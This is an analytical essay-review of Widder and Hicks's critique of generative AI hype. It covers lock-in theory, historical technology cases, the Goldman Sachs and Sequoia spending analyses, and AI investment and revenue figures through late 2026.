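# David Gray Widder and Mar Hicks on the Generative AI Hype Bubble

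## The essay, its authors and its argument

*Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* is a short 2024 essay by David Gray Widder, who studies the ethics of artificial intelligence, and Mar Hicks, a historian of computing. It is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of existing material. After the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, company leaders, investors and parts of the press presented such systems as inevitable. Widder and Hicks argue that these groups did so to sell the systems, and that the sales talk was losing its force by the summer of 2024. They also argue that the damage to the climate, workers and the information commons will last. The information commons is the shared stock of text, images and knowledge that the public can find, use and trust.

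### The authors

Widder earned his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the University of Texas at Austin School of Information's *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (2025), his findings draw on more than 110 interviews with software engineers and on fieldwork at NASA, Microsoft and Intel. He found that engineers who develop ethical worries about a product rarely have the power to act on them. He wrote the essay as a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech and moved to Texas in December 2025. He is the instructor of "AI, Hype, and Capitalism", a fall 2026 undergraduate course in the School of Information's *Topics in Social Informatics*. He has argued that "open-source" AI is not really open, because building or running it at scale requires resources that a few companies hold. The essay's warning about dependence on cloud companies, which rent out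 computing power, follows the same reasoning.

Hicks, a former systems administrator, is an associate professor at the University of Virginia's School of Data Science. Hicks's best-known book, *Programmed Inequality* (2017), argues that Britain lost its early lead in electronic computing by discarding most of its trained computer workers. Britain discarded them "simply because they were women", as the Social Science Research Council's *Mar Hicks* summarizes the argument. The essay cites the book to support its claim that technologies that look inevitable in retrospect were not inevitable. On a personal website, Hicks argues for studying technological failures alongside successes, which is more or less the essay's method.

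### Publication

On 8 May 2024 the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, part of the Ash Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, held a conference on the political economy of AI, meaning who pays for the technology, who controls it and who profits. Neither Widder nor Hicks is among the speakers in the Ash Center's *Conference on the Political Economy of AI*, but a panel of historians came close to their theme when it argued that innovation funded by investors on a vast scale is neither necessary nor eternal.

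Widder and Hicks posted a preprint on arXiv, an open repository of research papers, on 16 August 2024. The edited version, one of five essays in the Ash Center's collection from the conference, is undated but most likely appeared in the last months of 2024. Pascal writes in the introduction, *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection*, that the conference took place "earlier this year", which dates the collection to 2024, and the user bobalot had shared the essay on a technology forum by about December.

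The essay's description of a bubble that is deflating now refers to July 2024. The latest dated source in the edited version is from 25 July 2024. Editing changed some wording, including a sentence on coal plants, but added no evidence from the autumn.

The text runs to roughly 2,000 words with 54 notes and contains no new data. About ten of the notes cite scholarly books and articles. Most of the others cite journalism, company web pages and investors' research, and the claims about 2024 are only as reliable as those sources. For example, Widder and Hicks write that large language models, which generate text after learning to predict what comes next in a passage, often lower employees' productivity. They cite a Forbes article about a survey in which 77% of employees said AI had added to their workload. The survey is useful, but it records employees' views of their workload and doesn't measure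 how much they produce.

### Hype, bubble and deflation

Widder and Hicks never define the main words of their title, and a good deal turns on them.

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and serve to attract money, users or political support. An engineer who privately overrates a new system is mistaken, but this is not yet hype because a private opinion does not attract any of these. Whether a claim is hype also depends on the evidence available when it is made, so a 2023 forecast can be hype even if it comes true in 2026. The essay's clearest examples are businesses that added "AI" to their names to raise their share prices.

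A bubble is investment or valuation far above what later earnings can justify, so nobody can be certain of one until those earnings have arrived or failed to. Widder and Hicks write of a "hype bubble", extending the word to cover inflated public expectations as well as inflated prices. By contrast, an article that Slashdot reposted in September 2025 treats a hype bubble, in which the promise of a technology exceeds the reality, as separate from the overbuilding of data centres.

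An invented example shows why the separation matters. A company sells a pump that halves a farm's water use. It earns $10 million a year, and excited investors bid up its shares until the business is worth $2 billion, or 200 years of profit. Profits then triple, but the price still amounts to 67 years of profit, and the shares fall by 85%. Investors lose $1.7 billion when this bubble bursts, even though the pumps still save water. Nearby, a man sells magnetic clamps that he says make water easier for roots to absorb. The clamps are useless and hyped, but he has no shareholders or loans, so there is no bubble.

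Generative AI could therefore work without repaying its investors, and a crash would not show that it never worked. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that the current market reflects a real technological revolution, with bubbles in parts of it. The most likely bubbles include private firms with opaque valuations and data-centre projects that pay only if customers use nearly all their capacity. In *What Happens When the AI Bubble Bursts?*, the education writer Leon Furze explains that the promises made for a working technology have to grow when working is not enough to repay what investors have put in.

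Widder and Hicks use "deflation" to mean a slow loss of belief in the hype, as opposed to a sudden crash. They picture promoters slipping from the top of the stock exchanges without any swift devaluation. This image conflates belief with money. Public faith can drop while spending climbs, or share prices can fall while use grows, and Widder and Hicks give no rule for deciding whether the bubble is deflating in either case.

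### The argument in five premises

Widder and Hicks do not number their steps. In order, the steps are:

1. Claims that generative AI is inevitable are a sales strategy, not a forecast.
2. These claims cause early adoption that is hard to undo.
3. By mid-2024, belief in the hype was fading.
4. The harms do not fade with the belief.
5. So the end of the bubble repairs nothing.

An inevitability claim, in premise 1, is a claim that people will adopt a technology whatever anyone chooses, so resistance is pointless. Widder and Hicks hold that this was "never a statement of fact about the technology's robustness". Jascha Bareis and Andreu Belsunces have since taken a similar line. In an essay summarised in Human-IST's *Tech Policy Press Article* (2025), they regard hype as a deliberate project that steers the public imagination towards futures that often benefit elites. Still, a motive does not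 settle whether a claim is true, since a salesman's pitch can be both sincere and accurate. Premise 1 can safely say only that a claim of inevitability is poor evidence that the thing will happen when it comes from someone who profits if others believe it.

Premise 2 can hold even if the speakers are sincere, as long as their listeners act and end up with entrenchment, the state in which a technology stays in use because removing it costs more than keeping it. Entrenchment doesn't always follow. Widder and Hicks mention blockchain, the metaverse and virtual-reality goggles, which all had promoters but never became indispensable. Premise 2 is therefore a claim about likelihood, and they mostly word it that way, writing that early integration gives even a bad technology "a better chance" of sticking.

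Premise 3 describes the mood in July 2024, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it. If belief in generative AI had kept rising after that date, the essay's title and timing would no longer fit, but its warning would still hold. Premise 4 would become the conditional claim that the harms will remain whenever belief does fade. The carbon dioxide from a power station that ran in 2023, for example, would still be in the air.

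The difficulty with premise 4 is that different harms last for different reasons. Emissions persist for physical reasons, whether or not premise 2 is true. Dependence on cloud companies persists only if early adoption is hard to reverse, as premise 2 claims. Whether illustrators' pay recovers depends on whether editors keep their new preference for fast, cheap pictures. Premise 4 can therefore be true for some harms and not others, so each harm needs its own evidence.

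The argument also assumes that the hype caused the damage, and this assumption seems the most promising point to attack. If people use generative AI because they find it useful, then some of the emissions and some of the pressure on wages would have come without any exaggeration. Those would be harms of the technology itself, to weigh against its benefits. Widder and Hicks do not try to divide the harm between hype and ordinary use.

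The conclusion, premise 5, follows from premise 4 only in a narrow form. If the harms last, then deflation "does not undo the harm already caused", as the essay puts it. But the end of the bubble could still prevent a good deal of further harm, because a collapse in spending would mean fewer new data centres and lower carbon emissions.

None of the five premises requires generative AI to be useless. Even if the systems became very good, inevitability claims could be a sales strategy, early adoption could be hard to undo, and carbon could stay in the atmosphere. Widder and Hicks do plainly have a low opinion of generative AI, and they think its confident errors are a fundamental feature of how it works, with no clear fix. The argument also doesn't depend on the suspicion they raise near the end of the essay, that the hype may have been "always meant to fail" once its promoters had taken their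 profits. They pose that as a question and concede that it may never have a satisfactory answer.

### The essay among other critics

According to the essay, some people saw through the hype early. It cites four, including the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who criticize claims about AI on subjects from machine consciousness to art in their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, and its companion newsletter. Another, the technology industry critic Paris Marx, is closer to Widder and Hicks in politics. Marx's *The ChatGPT revolution is another tech fantasy* (2023) predicted that generative AI would enrich investors and "be deployed against everyone else". All three critics dispute that the technology is inevitable, and Marx's podcast has an episode with Bender and Hanna titled *Generative AI is Not Inevitable*.

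The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues differently. In *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun* (2024), he held that language models alone would never match general human intelligence, and that leading figures were quietly lowering their forecasts. One of his two examples was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in to say that he had not revised his forecasts; Marcus put the correction at the top. In a column for the Association for Computing Machinery, Marcus argued that if nobody can fix the models' tendency to invent facts, generative AI probably will not earn a trillion dollars a year. Each improvement in the models weakens Marcus's case more than Widder and Hicks's, most of which concerns the effects of selling generative AI.

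Others had already reported that the bubble was deflating. Ten days before the preprint, Fortune (2024) described a growing sense that it "has begun to deflate", and Marcus (2024), in *Five signs that the GenAI honeymoon is over*, dated it from November 2022 to July 2024. Widder and Hicks add the history. They compare the selling of AI with that of railways, electricity and IBM's office computers, and so offer a reason why a technology might stay after people stop believing in it.

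Widder and Hicks also put unusual weight on what the bubble will leave behind. They owe some of this emphasis to Hanna, who commented on drafts of the essay and whose article "The Grimy Residue of the AI Bubble" appeared three weeks before the preprint. In a passage that Furze quotes, Hanna expects the residue to coat "creative industries with a thick, sooty grime". Widder and Hicks discuss the damage to creative work alongside carbon emissions and polluted information, and connect all three to the historical pattern.

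The more familiar account of how hype ends is optimistic. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) describes the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which excitement rises and collapses while the technology matures into a stable, productive tool. The economist Carlota Perez found a similar pattern on a larger scale. According to Fortune (2025), her work shows that each of the great technologies since the late eighteenth century had a bubble and a crash at some point and left durable value, such as the railways.

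In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2023) had already considered what the AI bubble would leave behind. The dotcom crash left cheap servers and a generation of programmers trained at their employers' expense, and even the fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom left usable fibre-optic cable. Cryptocurrency, in his view, left almost nothing. He expected AI to leave small models that run on ordinary hardware and many more people who can handle data at scale, though he doubted that the largest models would earn enough to cover their electricity. Widder and Hicks list the damage that nobody can undo but not what people could salvage, so their essay cannot settle whether the boom will have been worthwhile.

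## How claims of inevitability entrench a technology, and who gains

If enough people believe that a technology is inevitable, their preparations can help make it so. In Widder and Hicks's account, makers and investors first say that everyone will soon need the technology. Buyers then rebuild their equipment and routines around it in advance, often before it works well. The makers count on this early integration to "save a spot" for a fuller version later. Removing the technology becomes expensive, because a buyer would have to undo all the other changes too, so even a poor product may stay.

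Economists call this pattern path dependence. Early choices narrow later ones because equipment, skills and habits build up around them. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian David (1985) asked why people still type on a layout designed in the 1870s to stop metal typebars from jamming. He found three conditions for lock-in. The parts of a system have to fit each other, as a typist's training has to fit the machine. Each new user has to make the system cheaper or more useful for the rest. And the investment, such as the typist's training, has to be hard to reverse.

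David added that if buyers look ahead, a system can beat its rivals merely because they expect it to win. Widder and Hicks do not cite him, but their argument depends on this theory, which explains how a sales pitch can change the result by changing expectations. Something similar happened with video recorders. Puffert reports in his survey *Path Dependence* that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS over Sony's Betamax because they saw others backing it and concluded that it would become the standard.

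A single firm can get stuck with a worse tool because switching is expensive. For example, a hypothetical insurer uses an AI tool to draft letters to claimants, and the tool's mistakes cost $400,000 a year more than a competing tool's would. Switching would cost $1.5 million, because the insurer has already retrained its staff, rewritten its forms and connected the tool to its payment system. A manager who compares that with only one year's loss will keep the worse tool.

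But one year is too short a period for the comparison. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* compares the switching cost with the present value of all future gains. At a discount rate of 10%, savings of $400,000 a year are worth about $995,000 today if they last three years and about $1.74 million if they last six. So the insurer should keep its current product if it expects both to be obsolete in three years, and switch if it expects to need one for six. If it had first tried the tool in a single office, leaving might have cost $100,000, which it would have recovered within months.

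### Who repeats the claim

Schools and universities added to the pressure from sellers to adopt generative AI. In a 2024 Q&A with the UVA School of Data Science, Hicks recalled that in 2023 "we were all supposed be beta testers", meaning unpaid testers of an unfinished product. School districts passed that message on to teachers, and university administrators told staff and students to use generative AI or at least be familiar with it. Hicks organized a conference that summer on "rethinking the inevitability of AI", partly because these institutions had skipped the discussion of whether to adopt it.

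By November 2026 some teachers were making the claim of inevitability themselves. In *Generative AI and the Generous Historian*, Budd (2026), a historian with no product to sell, writes that there are "compelling reasons why AI is here to stay". He had warned first-year students against writing with AI, but changed his mind after reading a report suggesting that students use it because they expect their careers to require it. This illustrates David's point about expectations. The students may be right about employers, but their preparation also gives employers a reason to expect the skill.

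A second interview with Hicks, Fast Company's *Historian Mar Hicks on why nothing about AI is inevitable* (2025), adds another reason a technology becomes harder to remove. Fast Company presents Hicks as viewing the pronouncements about AI and work as marketing that ends in deskilling. Deskilling lowers the competence a job requires and pushes out knowledgeable workers, leaving "brittle infrastructure" behind. If the insurer has dismissed the people who could write a good letter unaided, going back means finding and training new ones. Hicks's history of British computing describes a similar shortage, though it was caused by prejudice against women rather than a sales campaign.

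### The historical cases

Railways needed track, cars needed roads and electricity needed a grid, so each had to attract heavy spending before it could work on a large scale. Widder and Hicks are right that other outcomes were therefore possible. The distance between the rails, for example, could have been different. According to Puffert, the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from a coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's, and Spain has not converted to it because of the estimated $5 billion cost.

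But the entrenched choice was the track gauge, and people would presumably have wanted railways at any width. Much of the economists' evidence likewise concerns which version of a useful technology wins. Widder and Hicks need the stronger claim that a technology can become entrenched even when people would be better off without it.

Widder and Hicks's example of IBM doesn't quite show an inferior technology becoming hard to remove. IBM rearranged offices and routines to suit its computers, which is a clear case of integration, but Widder and Hicks do not show that the computers were worse than the alternatives. Watson, the AI product that IBM sold for health care, was a poor product with a powerful seller. Critics called it a "mismatch" for medicine and even "dangerous", but the essay offers no evidence that hospitals couldn't get rid of it.

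A technology can survive even if it is substandard for most of its potential users. Widder and Hicks cite a chapter by Halcyon Lawrence on speech recognition systems that, for much of their existence, could not recognize the accents of most of the world's English speakers. The systems spread anyway, presumably because they worked well enough for the customers the companies cared about most, and the people they failed had little say.

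Blockchain and the metaverse were promoted as inevitable, but neither became entrenched. The metaverse seems to have lacked David's three conditions. A firm that bought a few headsets could put them away without disrupting its payroll or its customers. Vagueness doesn't explain these failures. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that vague uses make hype more resilient, because promoters can rename the product or change its purpose after a disappointment, and the metaverse was extremely vague.

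Some generative AI is easy to abandon. Fortune (2026) quotes an adviser whose client had run 14 or 15 pilots of generative AI and AI agents since the start of the year. None spread through the company, partly because executives started from zero each time instead of building the pilots into their infrastructure. This wasted money but left the client free to stop using the technology. Whether generative AI becomes entrenched depends less on how many firms try it than on how many connect it to systems they cannot do without.

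### The period in which users can change a technology

Widder and Hicks argue that criticism matters most before the "black box" closes, meaning before a design settles and people stop questioning it. They cite Kline and Pinch's *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), a study of cars in the rural United States, but the study's findings are more hopeful than their argument.

Many farmers hated the car at first. It frightened horses and killed chickens, and its drivers were mostly rich people from the city. Some counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars. In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars. Kline and Pinch think that if the resistance had succeeded, the car might have remained a short-distance vehicle for cities.

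It failed largely because manufacturers needed rural customers and changed the product. Ford's Model T, which came out in late 1908, was cheap, easy to repair and high enough off the ground for rutted roads. The National Grange, a farmers' organization, had already declared the motor vehicle "a permanent feature of modern life" that summer. By 1920, 30% of farm households owned a car, compared with 24% of other households.

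Farmers then found uses for cars that the makers had not intended. They jacked up the back wheels and ran a belt from one to drive corn shellers, water pumps and washing machines. When a farm journal asked seven manufacturers about the practice in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or gears. Kline and Pinch count 22 other businesses that made kits for turning cars into tractors. Ford had once publicized farmers' improvisations, but in 1916 it told its dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted cars into trucks, and in 1918 it warned that such alterations would void an owner's warranty. Purpose-built trucks and tractors eventually took over most of the work.

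The basic design of the car had settled by about 1909, so much of this happened after the technology was supposedly closed to change. Users reopened it, and a manufacturer closed it again with contracts and new products. Kline writes elsewhere of "transformative resistance", meaning that resistance is often a negotiation over what a technology will become. The chance to reshape generative AI may therefore last longer than Widder and Hicks suggest. But farmers owned their cars and could modify them, while most chatbot users rent access to a system on somebody else's computers.

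### How often inferior products win

Economists have argued for decades about whether lock-in does much harm. Paul David reported that in US Navy experiments, typists were so much faster on the rival Dvorak keyboard that the gains repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still count its supposed inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article entrenched.

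Puffert's verdict is more mixed. He considers the early experiments dubious and thinks retraining typists would probably never pay for itself. But he also cites an ergonomist's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, and he thinks David was right that history keeps it in place more than merit does. That inefficiency is small compared with the damage Widder and Hicks have in mind.

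The theory does allow for larger ones. In a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer compares their current values and picks A, so B never gets its first user. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later.

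That answer seems strong where one AI product competes with another, because the owner of a better product can subsidize its early customers. It is weaker where the alternative is to use no AI, because nobody owns that option and few people profit from advertising it. One exception is a company that Widder and Hicks found boasting that its product was "100%" free of language models.

Britain's coal wagons are Puffert's strongest example of waste. The railways kept using small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. One historian estimates that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%, though another scholar puts the possible gains much lower. Collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to compensate the owners. The wagons were replaced only after the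 state had nationalized both the railways and the coal industry. The case still shows how a poor technology can last when the people who would pay for a change are not the ones who would benefit. A university that buys an AI system for its lecturers could be in a similar position.

These examples don't show how often claims of inevitability entrench a technology. Widder and Hicks chose their main examples knowing that railways, cars and electricity had succeeded. A fair test would start with every technology that sellers once called inevitable and count how many lasted. David acknowledged that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes over AI's future are largely disagreements about the history of technology. If so, the choice of historical examples has a large effect on those disputes.

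People may also adopt a technology because it is useful. Farmers bought cars once the cars suited them, and salesmanship seems a poor explanation for that. In *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026), the health researcher Maria Alejandra Pinero De Plaza lists convenience and social expectations alongside commercial incentives as reasons why adoption often outruns public control. Her account supports Widder and Hicks's view that it is hard to reverse course, but gives hype a smaller role. The best evidence of usefulness would be people continuing to use generative AI when they could freely stop, and use at firms that require it is much weaker evidence.

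### Who gains

Shareholders gain the quickest. Share prices rose at the companies that renamed themselves, and also at companies that merely mentioned AI when presenting their earnings. A shareholder who sells before the excitement passes keeps the profit whether or not the company builds anything. The label is useful for raising share prices because it is so loose. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI was a marketing term from the start, when researchers used it in a 1955 grant proposal to tie together diverse problems.

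McKinsey estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add $2.6 to $4.4 trillion to the economy, an amount Widder and Hicks compare with the annual output of the United Kingdom. McKinsey also sells advice on how to use AI. The estimate may have been sincere, but McKinsey, like other consultants, collects its fees in advance, whether or not the estimate comes true.

Founders and early investors can profit even from a business that fails. In *Research as Resistance*, Sramek and Yatani (2025) cite WeWork, which rented out shared offices. Its valuation fell from $47 billion to about $361 million in four years, yet its founder, Adam Neumann, had received nearly $1.7 billion for stepping down. Sramek and Yatani add that academics benefit in a smaller way, since papers on a fashionable technology help with grants and jobs. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of artificial general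 intelligence, AI that could match people at any intellectual task, adds a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to put off acting.

Cloud providers are the most important case, because Widder and Hicks expect their gains to outlast the hype. A firm that moves its work onto rented computers to use AI finds it hard to leave. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that technical and commercial barriers made it difficult for customers to change cloud provider. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that these deals could raise the developers' own switching costs. These findings support the claim that customers find it hard to leave, but they do not show that AI hype brought them to the cloud, and many had moved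 there long before ChatGPT.

AI firms depend on their suppliers, and the suppliers now depend on them too. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A supplier that builds data centres because of these commitments needs Anthropic to stay in business. If AI firms could not pay, their suppliers would own expensive buildings and chips with too few customers. Widder and Hicks treat the cloud companies as likely winners whatever happens to AI, which was more plausible in 2024 than it is now.

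### Whether the hype was meant to fail

Widder and Hicks's suspicion that the hype was "always meant to fail" combines two plans that are hard to reconcile, taking a quick profit and making customers dependent. Someone who plans to sell shares next month needs people to believe the hype only until then, but a cloud provider that wants to collect rent for twenty years needs its customers to stay in business and would lose heavily if the failure ruined them.

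The first plan exists on a small scale. Widder and Hicks cite a warning from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, about AI "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a share and then sell it. These schemes are weak evidence that the whole industry follows such a plan. In a discussion published in Hendrix's *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (2026), the political scientist Jascha Bareis asks whether the people who amplify hype are aware of the game they are playing. A journalist who repeats a chief executive's boast to attract readers helps the executive without sharing any plan. In the same discussion, the reporter Marché Arends thinks intent matters because she wants to know who is accountable for the harm.

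Profit alone does not prove intent, and Neumann's payout does not show that he wanted WeWork to collapse. Better evidence would be internal forecasts of failure from the same months as public promises of success, or executives selling their shares while urging others to buy. The best evidence of deliberate entrenchment would be documents in which a company explains that it designed a contract or a file format to stop customers leaving. Historians sometimes find such evidence. Kline and Pinch could show that Ford meant to stop the conversion of its cars, because the company had said so in letters to its dealers. Widder and Hicks cite nothing comparable from an AI company.

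## Whether the bubble was deflating

A social network user called ticho doubted the essay's title, asking, "Is the GenAI bubble deflating, though?" and reporting "more and more push for it from big tech". Widder replied, "We purposely didn't call it a pop, because it's a slower process". He thought the hype was deflating and cited growing scepticism among "business types". Both could have been right, since companies could sell AI harder while fewer people in business believed them.

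"Deflating" can refer to public belief in AI's promises, to share prices and investment, to revenue and use, or to what the systems can do. These can move in opposite directions. In *AI in 2026*, a forecast for the venture capital firm Sequoia, David Cahn wrote that "animal spirits have lulled" while AI companies were still producing strong results.

Several of the essay's signs from 2024 concern public belief. Adobe made ambiguous statements about training generative AI on its customers' work, and artists and other users protested until it clarified them. A rival then advertised that its own product was not a trick to get customers' media for AI training. This is evidence that people distrusted the companies, not that they doubted the technology. An illustrator who fears that a model will copy her style presumably thinks it can do so fairly well. The product sold as "100%" free of language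 models better supports the claim that the bubble was deflating, but one company's slogan is weak evidence about a whole market.

Widder and Hicks also report that Amazon and Google tried to lower business customers' expectations because of the technology's cost, errors and uncertain value. This is better evidence about both use and capability because the two companies were selling the technology.

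Public hostility has grown since then, but it is ambiguous in the same way. In *At some point you've got to make money*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes graduates booing mentions of AI at commencement ceremonies because they sense their futures disappearing. These graduates seem to believe the claims used to sell AI and to dislike what they promise.

### The Goldman Sachs report

The essay's other two signs come from finance. Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?* (2024) put planned spending on AI at about $1 trillion over the coming years, with little benefit so far. Widder and Hicks quote Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, as saying that AI "must be able to solve complex problems, which it isn't designed to do".

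Covello contrasted the cost of AI with that of the early internet, which let Amazon sell books more cheaply than a chain that had to pay for shops. He said AI did the opposite, replacing low-wage work with tremendously costly technology, and he doubted that its costs would fall far enough to change this.

Widder and Hicks leave out the report's more optimistic views. The economist Daron Acemoglu shared Covello's doubts, but three Goldman analysts did not. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks. He assumed that only 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be worth automating within ten years, and forecast that GDP would gain a total of 0.9% over the decade. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, expected AI to automate 25% of tasks eventually and to raise GDP by 6.1%. Most of the gap comes from how many tasks each expected AI to automate, and from Briggs's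 assumption that displaced workers would move into new kinds of work. The report is therefore evidence that investors disagreed about the payoff in June 2024, but not that the sceptics were winning.

Covello has since revised some of his views. Lichtenberg reports that in June 2026 Covello called consumer adoption "magnificent" and far beyond what he had expected. He had also predicted that weak share prices would force the big technology companies to restrain their spending, but they increased it. He had become more pessimistic about profits, saying that the industry, apart from the chip companies, had moved further from making money. He thought the chip companies were thriving at their customers' expense.

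### Sequoia's calculation

Cahn's *AI’s $600B Question*, which Sequoia published in June 2024, asks how much customers would have to pay for AI to justify the spending on data centres. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take Nvidia's yearly sales at their current pace. The $600 billion in the title implies about $150 billion.
2. Double it, because chips are only half the cost of a data centre. Energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest. This gives $300 billion.
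3. Double it again, because the businesses that buy the computing power need a gross margin of 50%, so they have to charge $2 for what costs them $1. This gives $600 billion.

Cahn then subtracted what he considered a generous guess at AI revenue, including $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. That left a shortfall of $500 billion.

The same method gives a much larger figure now. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Data-centre revenue was therefore roughly $108 billion, or $431 billion annualised, and doubling that twice gives $1.7 trillion. Cahn had reached $1.5 trillion in July 2026, in *AI’s $1.5T Question* (dcahn 2026).

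In the July update, Cahn explained that the result is the revenue one year's worth of equipment has to earn over its lifetime. If companies built for a single year and the equipment lasted five years, customers would need to pay about $345 billion a year. But if companies kept building at this pace, customers would eventually need to pay $1.7 trillion a year.

Actual revenue is far lower. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion, or 4% of $1.7 trillion. Other AI sellers would together need about 24 times as much to make up the difference. The rent Anthropic pays cloud companies cannot count towards the total, because customers' payments have to cover it.

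The gap between AI revenue and the revenue required has widened in dollars since 2024, but sellers now earn a larger share of the revenue required. In 2024 OpenAI, which had the largest share of AI revenue, was earning $3.4 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the $600 billion then required. The requirement has since almost tripled, while Anthropic alone now earns 20 times what OpenAI did then. Widder and Hicks saw no "clear pathway" to closing the gap, but Cahn now sees a clearer one in AI coding.

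The calculation is crude and has errors in both directions. It leaves out chips that Google and others design for themselves, so it probably understates the spending. It also assumes that revenue from AI customers has to cover every chip, although a company like Meta can use its chips to sell more advertising. The result is also sensitive to the margin. If sellers accepted 25% instead of 50%, they would need about $1.15 trillion.

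Cahn's 2024 conclusion was also more optimistic than a reader of Widder and Hicks would guess. He expected AI to create a huge amount of economic value and thought investors would suffer most of the harm.

### The causes the essay gives

Widder and Hicks attribute the deflation partly to the models' confident errors, which they blame on the probabilistic way language models work. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guessed instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions that each model failed to answer correctly. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

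All four models are probabilistic, so that feature cannot explain why one guesses about fifteen times as often as another. Developers can evidently reduce these errors a good deal. But a model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not make a model useful. The high rate for one of the strongest models also suggests that customers will tolerate many confident errors.

Covello's remark about complex problems now looks wrong if it was a claim about capability. Few problems are more complex than the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language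 in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

But Covello asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?", and a proof in number theory brings in very little money. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on the day of the release, so the systems' abilities can grow while investors lose confidence.

On productivity, the essay relies on the survey of employees' views of their workload. Two studies from 2026 measured output instead, though only for programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that colleagues reversed did not rise. However, developers under such an order might split their work into smaller changes.

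The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). These results count against the claim that AI "often" lowers productivity, at least in programming. They also show that most of the gain is lost before it reaches customers, which is a concern for anyone hoping to recover $1.7 trillion.

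Interest rates were a weak explanation for a deflating bubble in 2024. Widder and Hicks wrote that "easy money" had run out, but Goldman had forecast in a report that June that rate cuts would start in September, and the Federal Reserve did begin cutting then. ABC News' *Fed rate hike reflects new world of sticky inflation, faster growth* (2026) reported that the Fed was raising rates again by September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, reports that the largest cloud companies issued $121 billion in bonds in 2025. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks such borrowing is pushing up the yields on government debt. High rates did not stop the boom, but they are a greater burden now that its biggest spenders have to borrow.

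The essay's point about federal regulators held up worst. Lina Khan, whom it quotes as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, left in early 2025. In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. That may change, because Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that month.

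### Investment, revenue and share prices

Investment did not fall in the two years after the essay. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft totaled about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The plans for 2026 that Fortune listed in October total as much as $740 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

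Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, but much of that came from a one-off charge. The operating loss, a better guide to the business itself, was $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second.

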